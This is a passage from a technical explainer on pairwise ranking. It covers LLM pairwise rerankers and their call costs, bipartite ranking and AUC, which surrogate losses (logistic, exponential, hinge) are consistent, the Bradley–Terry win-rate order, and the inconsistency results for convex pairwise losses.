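The choice of sorting method hardly affected quality there, but it greatly changes how many times the model must run. Asking about every pair among 100 passages in both orders takes 9,900 calls. *Are Optimal Algorithms Still Optimal?* (Wisznia, Bolaños and colleagues, 2025) proposed QuickSort because it compares many items with the same pivot, so the model can process those comparisons together. With two comparisons per batch, QuickSort needed about 44% fewer batches than Heapsort. But the paper's main experiments used the median of three items as the pivot, and Ailon and Mohri's proof needs a uniformly random one. Ailon and Mohri's theorem also concerns pairwise errors, so it doesn't directly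 cover NDCG@10.

The theory also assumes that a judge's preference doesn't depend on which item comes first in the prompt, but language models often violate this. Figueiredo Paschmann, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learners as Efficient PRP Rerankers*, found that swapping the two documents reversed the choice on 20.6% of pairs. They asked about each pair once, with the documents in random order, which turns the bias into noise that averages out and takes half as many calls as asking in both orders. With a budget of 300 calls, this raised the NDCG@10 of bubble sort from 56.4 to 62.0. For strong judges, *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that asking in both orders reduces cycles more than a random order does, so the better choice depends on how limited the calls are.

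The number of cycles depends heavily on the question. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) measures inconsistency with the minimum feedback arc set, the smallest set of answers that any ordering must contradict. This set contained only 0.2% of the answers when the researchers asked models which of two numbers they would put first, but a third when they asked which number the model personally preferred.

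Larger models can also rank a whole list in one prompt. Su, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model-Enhanced Relational Operators*, compared this with pairwise methods on database rows. Their hit rate is the share of the true top k rows that a method finds:

| Method | Hit rate, GPT-5 | Hit rate, Qwen3-Max | Hit rate, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Cost with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole list in one prompt | 0.941 | 0.952 | 0.949 | $0.002 |
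| All pairs | 0.929 | 0.921 | 0.910 | $0.182 |
| QuickSort | 0.896 | 0.941 | 0.899 | $0.021 |
| One score per row | 0.776 | 0.805 | 0.798 | $0.011 |

Both pairwise methods clearly beat scoring rows separately, because the models often gave many rows nearly the same score. QuickSort did worse than all pairs with two of the three models, although its worst-case guarantee is better.

In the document search tests in *BlitzRank* (Agrawal, Nguyen and Kiela, 2026), comparing pairs still gave slightly better results than any other method. Averaged over 14 datasets and two models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, it scored 57.0 in NDCG@10 and used 324,000 tokens per query. The paper's own method scored 56.9 with 42,000 tokens. It has the model order ten documents at a time, infers further comparisons from the answers (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C), and treats documents in a cycle as tied.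 The documents in a cycle tended to be alike, with keyword-search scores that varied about 40% less than those of neighbouring documents. If they are also about equally relevant, the gaps between them in Balcan and colleagues' proof are small, and putting them in the wrong order does little harm.

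## Do pairwise losses work when items are either relevant or not?

The pairwise logistic and exponential losses are consistent when items are either relevant or not, but the hinge loss is not. With three or more items, a scoring function usually can't match every pairwise probability at once, but it can if the labels are yes-or-no and one item's label doesn't depend on another's.

Theorists call this task bipartite ranking. They usually treat the items as independent draws from one large population, in which item x is relevant with probability η(x) and a share p of all items is relevant. AUC is then the probability that a randomly drawn relevant item scores higher than a randomly drawn irrelevant one, with ties counted as half.

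### The best possible order

Draw two items with relevance probabilities η and η′. The pair affects AUC only if exactly one of them turns out to be relevant. That is the first item with probability η(1 − η′) and the second with probability η′(1 − η). The difference is

η(1 − η′) − η′(1 − η) = η − η′

The item with the higher probability of relevance, η, should go first, and the wrong order increases the expected ranking error in proportion to the difference between the two probabilities. A scoring function reaches the highest possible AUC if it sorts items by η, so any strictly increasing function of η is optimal.

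*On Theoretically Optimal Ranking Functions in Bipartite Ranking*, by Uematsu and Lee, derives the same order from hypothesis testing. If we call an item relevant when its score passes a threshold, then by the Neyman–Pearson lemma the best score is the likelihood ratio, which is how common items with the same features are among relevant items divided by how common they are among irrelevant ones. This ratio rises with η, so sorting by η finds as many relevant items as possible at any given false alarm rate and also gives the best AUC.

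### Why the logistic loss succeeds

In a pair with one relevant and one irrelevant item, the odds that the first is the relevant one are

η(1 − η′) / (η′(1 − η)) = [η/(1 − η)] / [η′/(1 − η′)]

The right-hand side is the first item's odds of being relevant divided by the second's. Taking logarithms turns the ratio into a difference of log-odds. The result is the Bradley–Terry model, with each item's log-odds of relevance as its score. Comparisons built from independent yes-or-no labels always fit this model, though human comparisons may not.

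If items A, B and C are independently relevant with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.65, their log-odds are −0.41, 0 and 0.62. When exactly one of A and C is relevant, it is C with probability 0.39/(0.39 + 0.14), or 73.6%. Applying the logistic function to the difference between their log-odds, 1.02, gives the same probability.

The pairwise logistic loss for any two items is lowest when their score difference equals the log-odds that the first is the relevant one. Scoring every item by its log-odds of relevance therefore minimizes the loss on every pair. The bound for binary classification applies unchanged, so if the excess pairwise loss is Δ, the excess AUC loss is at most √(2Δ).

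The exponential loss works in the same way, with half the log-odds as the best score. Uematsu and Lee proved that very few other losses do. Among smooth, decreasing convex losses φ, one score per item can give every pair its best margin only if φ′(−s)/φ′(s) = exp(s/α) for some positive α. The logistic loss has α = 1 and the exponential loss has α = 1/2. For other losses, the best scores are a compromise between pairs. Menon and Williamson (2014), in *Bayes-Optimal Scorers for Bipartite Ranking*, also found that the best scoring function is easy to determine only in special cases.

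### How the hinge loss creates ties

For a single pair, the hinge loss is lowest when the more probable item leads by exactly 1. Three items can't satisfy this. If C leads B by 1 and B leads A by 1, C leads A by 2. For the three items above, each making up a third of the population, the best scores are:

| Item | Probability of relevance | Best logistic score | Best hinge score |
|---|---|---|---|
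| A | 0.40 | −0.41 | 0 |
| B | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.62 | 1 |

Minimizing the hinge loss gives A and B the same score, although B is more likely to be relevant. Raising B's score from 0 to a small number t lowers the loss on the A–B pair by 0.10t, because B is the relevant one with probability 0.30 and A with probability 0.20. But C's lead over B is then less than 1, which raises the loss on the B–C pair by 0.15t. Raising C by t as well restores that lead, but C then leads A by more than 1. The extra lead doesn't reduce the hinge loss when C is the relevant one, and it adds 0.14t for the cases where A is. Both changes increase the total loss, so A and B stay tied. The tie lowers the AUC from 0.611 to 0.589, and more data does not fix this.

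This example meets the conditions of a counterexample in *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization* (Gao and Zhou, 2012). In a December 2011 technical report, Uematsu and Lee had already proved that the hinge loss is inconsistent for AUC. Gao and Zhou gave a shorter proof.

Uematsu and Lee also showed that the hinge loss never reverses two items if the best scoring function is unique up to a constant. When the set of items is discrete, neighbours in the correct order get scores that differ by either 0 or 1, and items whose probabilities are too close can end up tied.

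They then calculated how much error the hinge loss adds when items have one feature, normally distributed with variance 1 around 1 for relevant items and around −1 for irrelevant ones. The best ranking puts 7.87% of mixed pairs (one relevant and one irrelevant item) in the wrong order. The best scoring function under the hinge loss is a step function, which gets 8.91% wrong. The difference of about one pair in a hundred is small, but it remains even with unlimited data.

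### Calibration is not enough

The hinge loss is not consistent with AUC, even though it is classification-calibrated. Gao and Zhou adapted calibration to pairs by requiring that, for any two items with different probabilities, every score difference that misorders or ties them has a strictly higher expected loss than the best score difference. They proved that this condition is necessary but not sufficient for consistency with AUC. It is not sufficient because an item's score affects all of its pairs. The absolute loss |1 − v| is also calibrated but inconsistent, and it gives items A, B and C the same scores as the hinge loss (0, 0 and 1).

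Gao and Zhou also showed that a pairwise loss is consistent for AUC if it is convex, differentiable everywhere and non-increasing, with a negative slope at zero. Their proof compares the slopes of the loss for two items, A and B, to show that if B is more likely to be relevant, it must score higher than A once training has reached the minimum.

1. Each pair pushes its relevant item's score up and its irrelevant item's score down, with a force equal to the steepness of the loss at their score difference. At the minimum, these forces must cancel for each item.
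2. B is relevant more often than A, so it is pushed up more often and down less often.
3. A convex loss is steeper when the relevant item has a smaller lead. Since B's score is no higher than A's, each upward push on B is at least as strong as the corresponding push on A, and each downward push is no stronger.
4. The net force on B is therefore greater than the net force on A, so they can't both be zero. The negative slope at zero ensures that the difference is strict.

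This argument does not apply to the hinge loss, because its slope has no single value at its corner. In the example, C leads both A and B by exactly 1, which is at the corner. The force there can take any value between zero and full strength, so the forces on A and B can both cancel while the two are tied.

The logistic, exponential and squared hinge losses all satisfy the condition. So does a hinge loss whose corner is smoothed between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, for any ε above zero. For the three items, however, this smoothed loss puts B above A by only about 1.5ε when ε is small. With ε = 0.01, the gap is 0.015, which a model trained on limited data could easily miss.

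The hinge loss works if there is no noise, meaning that every item is certainly relevant or certainly irrelevant. Every misordered or tied pair has a hinge loss of at least 1, and without noise a scoring function can in principle reduce the total loss to zero. Gao and Zhou conclude that the excess AUC loss is then at most the excess hinge loss. For the logistic loss, the corresponding bound is Δ/log 2, or about 1.44Δ. This bound grows in proportion to Δ, whereas the general bound grows with the square root of Δ.

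### Training on single items

Ordinary logistic regression predicts whether each item is relevant, without using pairs. Its best score for an item is also that item's log-odds of relevance, so with unlimited data and an unrestricted model it produces the same ranking as pairwise logistic training.

Agarwal (2014), in *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses*, proved how quickly the AUC approaches its maximum. The argument converts each score back into a predicted probability q(x):

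1. If a model puts two items in the wrong order, the gap between their true probabilities is at most the sum of its errors on the two items. Averaging over pairs shows that the excess AUC loss is at most the average of |q(x) − η(x)| divided by p(1 − p).
2. A loss is strongly proper if predicting q when the truth is η always costs at least (λ/2)(q − η)² more than predicting η, for some fixed λ above zero. The logistic loss satisfies this with λ = 4.
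3. A small excess loss therefore means a small average squared error, and so a small average error.

For the logistic loss, the result is

excess AUC loss ≤ √Δ / (√2 · p(1 − p))

where Δ is now the excess loss on single items. Agarwal's result also covers the exponential, squared and squared hinge losses, the last two with scores limited to the range from −1 to 1. The ordinary hinge loss is not strongly proper, because its best score doesn't determine the probability.

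The bound weakens when relevant items are rare. The factor multiplying √Δ is 2.8 if half the items are relevant and 71 if 1% are. Kotłowski, Dembczyński and Hüllermeier avoided this dependence in *Bipartite ranking through minimization of univariate loss* (2011) by giving relevant items a weight of 1/(2p) and irrelevant items a weight of 1/(2(1 − p)), so that both groups count equally. This adds the same constant to every item's best score, so the order doesn't change, and the bound becomes 2√Δ. But, as Agarwal points out, an algorithm isn't given p. It can estimate p from the data, but then the bound no longer holds exactly.

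Training on single items also takes less computation than training on pairs. In one of Uematsu and Lee's simulations, 2,000 relevant and 2,000 irrelevant items formed four million pairs. Exact training with the hinge loss required almost too much computation to be practical, so they approximated it with 1,500 selected pairs.

They also tested the three losses on 97,139 film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, where the task was to rank ratings of 4 or 5 above lower ones. LogitBoost, which minimizes the logistic loss on single items, had the highest average AUC in every setting. RankBoost, which uses the exponential loss on pairs, generally beat a boosting method that used the hinge loss on pairs. The differences grew with the number of training pairs, as expected if the hinge loss has an error that more data can't remove.

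The classification method AdaBoost minimizes the exponential loss on single items, as RankBoost does on pairs. With unlimited data, the best score for both is half the log-odds of relevance, though RankBoost's scores can all be shifted by any constant. Gao and Zhou proved bounds showing that a scoring function that nearly minimizes AdaBoost's loss also has nearly the best AUC, and that one that nearly minimizes RankBoost's loss classifies nearly as well as possible once a suitable threshold is added. They report that Rudin and Schapire showed in 2009 that the two methods are equivalent on a finite training set, but only if the relevant and irrelevant items contribute equally.

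### When labels depend on each other

The derivation for the logistic loss assumed that the two labels are independent. In the "mercury" example they are not, because a searcher wants either the planet pages or the metal page. If they were independent, the pages' log-odds of 0.41 and −0.41 would mean that a planet page wins 69% of its comparisons with the metal page, but it wins only 60%. Pairwise logistic training still orders these pages correctly, but it can get the order wrong when labels depend on each other in other ways.

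This matters in multilabel ranking, where a system orders the possible tags for one document. Suppose 45% of editors would tag a news article "business" only, 20% "sport" only, 20% both "sport" and "football", and 15% none of these. The tags are the items, and the order with the best expected AUC puts "business" (45%) above "sport" (40%) and "sport" above "football" (20%).

The scores that minimize the pairwise logistic loss are 1.16 for "business", 1.25 for "sport" and 0 for "football", which wrongly puts "sport" above "business". No editor chooses "football" without "sport", so the loss on that pair always falls as "sport" scores further above "football". This pushes "sport" past "business". Fitting a logistic regression to each tag separately gives scores of −0.20, −0.41 and −1.39, which rank the tags correctly.

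In *Consistent Multilabel Ranking through Univariate Loss Minimization* (2012), Dembczyński, Kotłowski and Hüllermeier proved the general result that the single-label versions of the logistic and exponential losses are consistent for this task, and gave bounds on the excess ranking loss. Earlier work had shown that the pairwise versions are inconsistent. If the number of mixed pairs M varies, each set of labels needs a weight of 1/M. The best logistic score for item i is then log(v_i / (E[1/M] − v_i)), where v_i = E[y_i/M] is the quantity by which Balcan and colleagues sort the items in their proof. This score increases with v_i, so the order is correct.

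### Several sets of labels

An item may also have several yes-or-no labels, such as whether a document is relevant and whether users click on it. *Bipartite Ranking From Multiple Labels* (Lukasik, Menon and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to combine such labels into one ranking. Loss aggregation computes a separate AUC for each label and maximizes their weighted sum. Label aggregation adds up each item's labels and trains the model to rank items with higher totals first.

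Let η_k(x) be the probability that item x has label k, π_k the share of all items with that label, and a_k its chosen weight. Lukasik and colleagues proved that loss aggregation ranks items by the sum over labels of

a_k η_k(x) / (π_k(1 − π_k))

The division appears because each AUC is an average over that label's mixed pairs. A rare label has few such pairs, so each one counts for more. With label aggregation, if the penalty for misordering two items is the difference between their totals, the best ranking sorts by the sum of the η_k(x). If every misordered pair has the same penalty, the best ranking can be worse than another ranking on one label's AUC and no better on any other's.

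In Lukasik and colleagues' example, 40% of documents are relevant and 1% were published in the last day. With equal chosen weights, loss aggregation multiplies relevance by 4.2 and recency by 101, so when the labels are certain, an irrelevant document from today outranks every relevant document from last week. They call this "label dictatorship". Setting each weight a_k to π_k(1 − π_k) would fix this, because it cancels the division in their formula and makes loss aggregation give the same order as label aggregation.

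The differences in their experiments were small. They trained models with the pairwise logistic loss on bank customer data, with the share of customers who had a mortgage set to 90%:

| Method | AUC for mortgage | AUC for other loans |
|---|---|---|
| Loss aggregation, equal weights | 0.626 | 0.555 |
| Label aggregation | 0.616 | 0.562 |

On the MSLR web search data, both methods had an AUC of 0.73 for clicks, and label aggregation had a higher AUC for relevance (0.68 versus 0.67).

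These formulas describe the rankings that maximize the combined AUCs, and Lukasik and colleagues leave surrogate losses to future work. The guarantee for one set of labels doesn't carry over automatically, because pairs pooled from several labels don't always fit the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose three documents have relevance probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, and click probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. If every pair with one positive and one negative document, under either label, counts as one comparison, the first document beats the second 70% of the time and the second beats the third 70% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that the first beats the third 84% of the time, but it actually does so 90% of the time.

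## What order does pairwise logistic training find when comparisons conflict?

When no set of scores fits the comparisons, as with the pooled relevance and click labels above, the fitted scores are a compromise. Their order depends on how often each item beats the others and how often each pair appears in the data.

### Comparisons that fit the model

If the Bradley–Terry model holds, one set of scores minimizes the logistic loss on every pair at once, as with independent yes-or-no labels. These are the items' true scores, so training on unlimited data recovers them, up to a constant added to all of them, even if some pairs appear a thousand times as often as others.

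Training can order all the items only if the comparisons connect them. If judges compare A only with B, and C only with D, the data determine the score gap within each pair. But adding 5 points to the scores of both A and B doesn't change the predicted win rate for either pair, so the order of A and C remains arbitrary. Comparing B with C as well would connect all four items and determine their order.

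With limited data, some of the best scores may also be infinite. If A wins all its comparisons, for example, raising its score always lowers the loss. The best scores are all finite only if, however we split the items into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. Butler and Whelan, in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, use the graph of wins to analyse the data when this condition fails and some estimated win probabilities become 0 or 1.

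The accuracy of the scores also depends on which pairs judges compare. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) cites a result for pairs chosen at random: the largest error in any score shrinks to zero as the number of items n grows, if the average item is compared with at least (log n)³ others. For 1,000 items, that is about 330 opponents each, or a third of all pairs, though fewer may be enough. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2021) bounds the average error for any choice of pairs, even when win probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

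### The win-rate order

Now suppose that the model may be wrong, but that every pair appears equally often. Let P_ij be the probability that i beats j, and write σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) for the logistic function. Setting the gradient of the expected loss to zero gives one equation for each item i:

Σ_j P_ij = Σ_j σ(s_i − s_j), summing over all j other than i

The left side is the number of wins we expect if item i meets every other item once, and the right side is the number the fitted scores predict. Training matches these totals even when it can't match the individual win rates.

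Adding 1/2 to both sides, as if each item also tied with itself, makes the right side the same function for every item, Σ_j σ(x − s_j) over all j, evaluated at x = s_i. This function always increases with x, so an item with more expected wins has a higher score. Pairwise logistic training therefore sorts items by their average probability of beating the others, which is called the win-rate order or Borda order.

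*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) gives a similar proof from the gradient. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) credits Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023) with observing the link for reward models and proves a stronger result for training with a penalty on large scores. Two datasets with the same average win rates produce the same fitted scores, even if their individual pairs differ.

The win-rate order can contradict the majority on a pair. Suppose item 1 beats item 2 in 51% of comparisons and item 3 in 60%, while item 2 beats item 3 in 95%:

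| Item | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 51% | 60% | 55.5% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 49% | – | 95% | 72% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 40% | 5% | – | 22.5% | 0 |

Item 2 comes first, although item 1 beats both of the others. Matching item 2's 95% win rate over item 3 exactly would take a score lead of 2.94, while matching item 1's 60% win rate over item 3 would take a lead of only 0.41. The fitted scores reduce the first lead and increase the second, but item 2 still ends up above item 1, giving item 1 only a 38% predicted chance of beating it.

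Here the mistake is small. Measured by pairwise disagreement, the order 1, 2, 3 contradicts 0.94 preferences on average, and the order 2, 1, 3 contradicts 0.96. With more items the mistake can be much larger. Suppose item 1 beats item 2 in 90% of comparisons but beats items 3 and 4 in only 51% each, while item 2 beats both of them in 99%. Item 1 then has 1.92 expected wins and item 2 has 2.08, so item 2 comes first even though it usually loses to item 1.

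Whether this is a mistake depends on the measure. Item 2 belongs first if the aim is to put the item most likely to beat a randomly chosen rival at the top. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the Borda order as favouring broad acceptability over winning each pairwise contest. But the Borda order depends on which rivals are on the list. In the three-item example, removing item 3 puts item 1 back on top.

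### Pairs that appear unequally often

Real data rarely contain every pair equally often. In web search, for example, people click on only one or two results and give no feedback on the rest. Duchi and colleagues therefore let each preference have its own weight. Let a_ij be the average weight of the preference for i over j. This average reflects both how often the preference occurs and how much it counts. The net preference for i over j is a_ij − a_ji.

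Finding the order with the lowest pairwise disagreement is NP-hard in general, so Duchi and colleagues looked for a setting where it is easy. Their low-noise condition requires that if there are net preferences for i over j and for j over k, the net preference for i over k is at least as large as the sum of those two. This rules out cycles and means that indirect comparisons never contradict direct ones.

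Grades satisfy the condition with equality when each preference is weighted by the difference in grade, because net preferences then add up exactly along any path. The three-item example above fails the condition because the net preferences for item 1 over item 2 (0.02) and item 2 over item 3 (0.90) add up to 0.92, while the net preference for item 1 over item 3 is only 0.20.

If every pair appears equally often, the condition is enough for logistic training to find the correct order. It guarantees that the item with the net preference in a pair also has the higher average win rate. With unequal weights, Duchi and colleagues proved that no loss built from a convex function of score differences is consistent, even under the low-noise condition. Their proof for a related family of losses uses these weights:

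| Preference | Weight |
|---|---|
| 1 over 2 | 0.25 |
| 2 over 3 | 0.01 |
| 1 over 3 | 0.50 |
| 3 over 1 | 0.24 |

We can read them as 100 comparisons. Item 1 beats item 2 in all 25 of their meetings, and item 2 beats item 3 in their only meeting. The net preferences are 0.25 for item 1 over item 2, 0.01 for item 2 over item 3, and 0.26 for item 1 over item 3. The condition therefore holds, and the correct order is 1, 2, 3. The logistic loss is lowest at scores of 0, −3.26 and −0.79 for items 1, 2 and 3, which put item 3 above item 2.

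Item 2 never beats item 1, so the loss on that pair keeps falling as the gap between their scores grows. Only item 2's single win over item 3 opposes this, and its weight of 0.01 is too small to stop item 2 from falling until the gap reaches at least log 24, or 3.18. Item 3 beats item 1 in 24 of their 74 meetings, which keeps its score within 0.80 of item 1's.

Minimizing any convex loss with a negative slope at zero gives the wrong order in this example. Let G_ij be the steepness of the loss at the score difference s_i − s_j, and multiply each preference's weight by its steepness. At the minimum, as in Gao and Zhou's proof, the products for the preferences that favor an item have the same sum as the products for the preferences against it.

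1. Suppose that the minimum has the correct order, 1, 2, 3. The forces on item 2 cancel when 0.25 G_12 = 0.01 G_23, so G_23 = 25 G_12.
2. The forces on item 1 cancel when 0.25 G_12 + 0.50 G_13 = 0.24 G_31.
3. A convex loss is at least as steep on a violated preference as on a satisfied one. The order violates the preference for 3 over 1 and satisfies the one for 2 over 3, so G_31 is at least G_23. The right side of step 2 is therefore at least 0.24 × 25 G_12, or 6 G_12.
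4. Item 1 leads item 3 by more than it leads item 2, so G_13 is at most G_12. The left side of step 2 is therefore at most 0.75 G_12.

Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other unless G_12 is zero. But then G_31 would also be zero, and the loss has a negative slope at zero, so it must be steep where the preferred item has the lower score. The correct order is possible only if the preference for item 2 over item 3 has a weight of at least 0.08.

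In the table above, the mistake adds only 0.01 to the pairwise disagreement, out of a total weight of 1, but it can add more. With weights of 0.18, 0.06, 0.50 and 0.26 in the same order, the low-noise condition still holds, the logistic scores are 0, −1.35 and −0.88, and the mistake adds 0.06. A mistake can also change which item ranks first. If we swap weights so that 1 over 2 has a weight of 0.01 and 2 over 3 has a weight of 0.25, the scores become 0.79, 3.26 and 0, and item 2 ranks first instead of item 1.

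Counting each pair equally fixes the example, giving scores of 0, −1.17 and −2.34. But it ranks items by win rate, which can be wrong when the low-noise condition fails. Duchi and colleagues also considered losses that require a larger lead for stronger preferences, φ(s_i − s_j − h(a_ij)), where h increases with the weight a_ij. But if all the observed preferences have equal strength, the required lead is constant, so the loss is another convex function of the score difference and the same argument applies.

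### Counting net wins

A linear loss avoids the problem if it includes a penalty on large scores. Duchi and colleagues proposed

Σ a_ij (s_j − s_i) + ν Σ r(s_i)

where the first sum covers the observed preferences and the second covers the items. The function r is a strictly convex penalty that grows faster than any linear function, such as r(s) = s², and ν is a positive number that sets its strength. Without the penalty, the loss would fall forever as the scores spread out.

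Each preference now pushes its two items apart with the same force at any score difference, so item 1's wins over item 2 keep their effect as the gap grows. Grouping the terms by item gives −s_i N_i + ν s_i² for item i, where N_i = Σ_j (a_ij − a_ji) is its net wins. The score that minimizes this is N_i/(2ν), so the loss sorts items by net wins. In the 100-comparison example, the net wins are 0.51, −0.24 and −0.27, which gives the correct order, though items 2 and 3 are close.

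The low-noise condition guarantees this order. Suppose there is a net preference for item i over item k. If there is also a net preference for k over a third item j, the condition makes the net preference for i over j at least as large. If there is instead a net preference for j over i, the condition makes the net preference for j over k larger. Item i therefore does at least as well as k against every other item, and it is preferred to k, so it has more net wins than k.

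Outside the low-noise condition, the linear loss can fail where logistic training succeeds. Suppose the Bradley–Terry model holds, item 1 beats item 2 in 60% of comparisons, and item 2 beats item 3 in 90%, so item 1 beats item 3 in 93%. If 10 of every 100 comparisons are between items 1 and 2, 10 are between 1 and 3, and 80 are between 2 and 3, item 1 has about 11 net wins and item 2 has 62. The linear loss ranks item 2 first because most of its comparisons are with the weakest item, while the logistic loss recovers the true scores. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) notes that when some pairs are never compared, rankings based on wins can differ from the Bradley–Terry ranking even if the model holds.

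Duchi and colleagues compared the losses on 100,000 MovieLens ratings, which 943 users gave to 1,682 films on a scale of 1 to 5. They sampled pairs of films that the same user had rated, weighted each pair by the difference between the ratings, and trained a linear model on features such as the film's age, genre and average rating. The table shows the average weighted disagreement on test pairs over 15 runs, where lower is better:

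| Training pairs | Hinge | Logistic | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.478 | 0.479 | 0.465 |
| 80,000 | 0.480 | 0.478 | 0.462 |
| 160,000 | 0.474 | 0.474 | 0.461 |

The linear loss had the lowest error in all but one run, and the gap remained with eight times as much data. This doesn't show that the inconsistency caused the gap, because each user rated a film only once. One user's preferences therefore never conflict, and a model that could give each user's films any scores would order them all correctly under any of the three losses. The conflicts arise because the linear model uses the same feature weights for every user.

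### Other assumptions about the noise

In *Statistical Consistency of Ranking Methods in A Rank-Differentiable Probability Space* (2012), Lan, Guo and colleagues argued that the negative result depends on which preferences are possible. They found the result surprising because pairwise methods work well in practice, where judges usually give each document a grade. The 2010 proof for ordinary pairwise losses includes a person who prefers document 2 to document 3 and document 3 to document 1, but has no preference between 2 and 1. Grades can't produce this, because grading 2 above 3 and 3 above 1 also puts 2 above 1.

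Their alternative condition compares each possible set of grades with the set produced by swapping two items' grades. If i belongs above j, every set of grades that puts i above j must be at least as probable as its swapped version, and at least one must be more probable. They call a distribution rank-differentiable if the pairs that pass this test form a consistent order, possibly with ties.

They proved that pairwise losses are then consistent for weighted pairwise disagreement if φ is convex, non-negative, non-increasing and differentiable, with a negative slope at zero, and if the weight of a pair doesn't shrink as the gap between its two grades grows. The proof exchanges scores as well as grades. If training put j above i, exchanging their scores would lower the loss for the more probable set of grades in each such pair of sets, and raise it by the same amount for the less probable one.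 The expected loss would fall, so the original scores couldn't have minimized it.

Independent yes-or-no labels meet the condition, so the theorem agrees with the previous section, where the logistic loss succeeded. The theorem doesn't cover the ordinary hinge loss, which has a corner.

However, grades alone do not make pairwise losses consistent. The tags in the earlier news example are two-level grades, and the net preferences satisfy the low-noise condition, since 0.05 for "business" over "sport" and 0.20 for "sport" over "football" add up to the 0.25 for "business" over "football". Yet pairwise logistic training put "sport" above "business". Lan and colleagues' condition excludes this case, because 20% of editors chose "sport" and "football" but none chose "business" and "football". Their theorem therefore depends on the symmetry between items that their condition requires, as well as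 on grades. They note that it is hard to know what distribution real labels follow.

Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014), in *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data*, asked which methods converge to an optimal ranking when the comparisons are random and independent. Their conditions concern the win rates for each pair, and their version of "low noise" differs from that of Duchi and colleagues. It requires only that whenever i beats j more than half the time, i also has the higher average win rate. The last column of the table shows which item each method puts first in the example with win rates of 51%, 60% and 95%:

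| Method | Score of an item | Condition for convergence | First item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank centrality | Share of time that a random walk, which moves towards winners, spends on the item | Bradley–Terry | 2 |
| Least squares | Fitted so that score differences are close to the log-odds | Bradley–Terry | 2 |
| Win rate | Average win rate | Win rates agree with majorities | 2 |
| Logistic | Fitted by maximum likelihood | Win rates agree with majorities | 2 |
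| Support vector machine | Weighted sum of win rates, with a learned weight for each opponent | Some weighted sum agrees with majorities | 1 |

Rajkumar and Agarwal were surprised that logistic training, which assumes the Bradley–Terry model, converges under a more general condition. The win-rate identity explains this when every pair counts equally. The support vector machine succeeds in the example because it can give no weight to results against item 3. If we count only results against items 1 and 2, with half a win for items 1 and 2 against themselves, item 1 has 1.01 wins, item 2 has 0.99 and item 3 has 0.45.

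### Combining comparisons before training

Another solution is to cancel out conflicting preferences before computing the loss. Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2013), in *The asymptotics of ranking algorithms*, first strengthened their negative result, removing an assumption about the shape of the convex function and most of those about the weights. They then proposed averaging many people's preferences for the same query and training on

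Σ max(a_ij − a_ji, 0) φ(s_i − s_j)

This loss depends only on the net preferences. In the 100-comparison example, item 1's 50 wins and 24 losses against item 3 become a net preference of 0.26, and no term pulls item 3's score towards item 1's. The order 1, 2, 3 satisfies all three net preferences, so the loss approaches zero as the scores spread out in that order. If item 3 scores at least as high as item 2, the logistic version can't fall below 0.01 × log 2, or about 0.007. The loss is consistent for pairwise disagreement whenever the net preferences contain no cycle, a weaker requirement than the low-noise condition. However, the scores have no finite optimum, so they can no longer be used to estimate win probabilities.

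With limited data, Duchi and colleagues choose a number k and average the loss over all groups of k judgments for the same query. Larger groups bring the averages closer to the true preferences but also make the estimate noisier. For a fixed class of models, they proved that the estimated loss converges if k grows without limit but more slowly than the square root of the number of judgments. The number of possible groups is enormous, so training uses a random sample of them.

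Aggregation can also turn the comparisons into a score for each item, to be used as a label for a different loss. The ranking can depend on the scoring method. In the first three-item example, average win rates would again put item 2 first, while net preferences would put item 1 first. For prediction tasks in general, Cheng and Duchi showed that, under a condition on the noise, training on majority votes can be consistent even when training on individual labels with the same surrogate is not.

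In a web search experiment, Duchi and colleagues generated between 200,000 and 1.6 million comparisons from the Bradley–Terry model, using the relevance grades of results for 10,000 Bing queries as the true scores. They trained a linear model on 136 features, once with the pairwise logistic loss and once with a squared loss whose targets came from aggregated comparisons. The logistic loss gave better NDCG when k was small. The aggregated loss was better when k was larger, and its advantage grew with the number of comparisons.

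These comparisons followed the Bradley–Terry model, though, so logistic training would have found the correct order if the trained model could represent any scoring function. The difference therefore comes from how the two losses fit a limited model, and the squared loss had targets designed for NDCG.

Aggregation requires several judgments about the same items. If each query has only one judgment, no preferences cancel, and the loss on net preferences is the same as the ordinary pairwise loss.

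## For which ranking measures does no convex loss work?

No convex loss on item scores is consistent for pairwise disagreement, average precision (AP) or expected reciprocal rank (ERR). The counterexamples in the previous section concern losses built from pairs, but a 2012 theorem by Calauzènes and colleagues also covers listwise losses. It applies to every loss that, for each possible label, is a convex function of the query's scores, including those designed for one of these measures, such as SVMmap for AP. ERR was the official measure of the Yahoo! Learning to Rank Challenge, where most participants used convex losses.

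### Averaging two good rankings

Suppose that 20% of judges prefer item 1 to item 2, item 2 to item 3, and item 1 to item 3. The other 80% express only one preference, for item 3 over item 1. The six possible orders have these costs:

| Order | Contradicted preferences | Expected pairwise disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 1 | 1 over 2, 1 over 3 | **0.4** |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 over 3, 2 over 3 | **0.4** |
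| 3, 2, 1 | 1 over 2, 2 over 3, 1 over 3 | 0.6 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 over 1 | 0.8 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 2 over 3, 3 over 1 | 1.0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 over 2, 3 over 1 | 1.0 |

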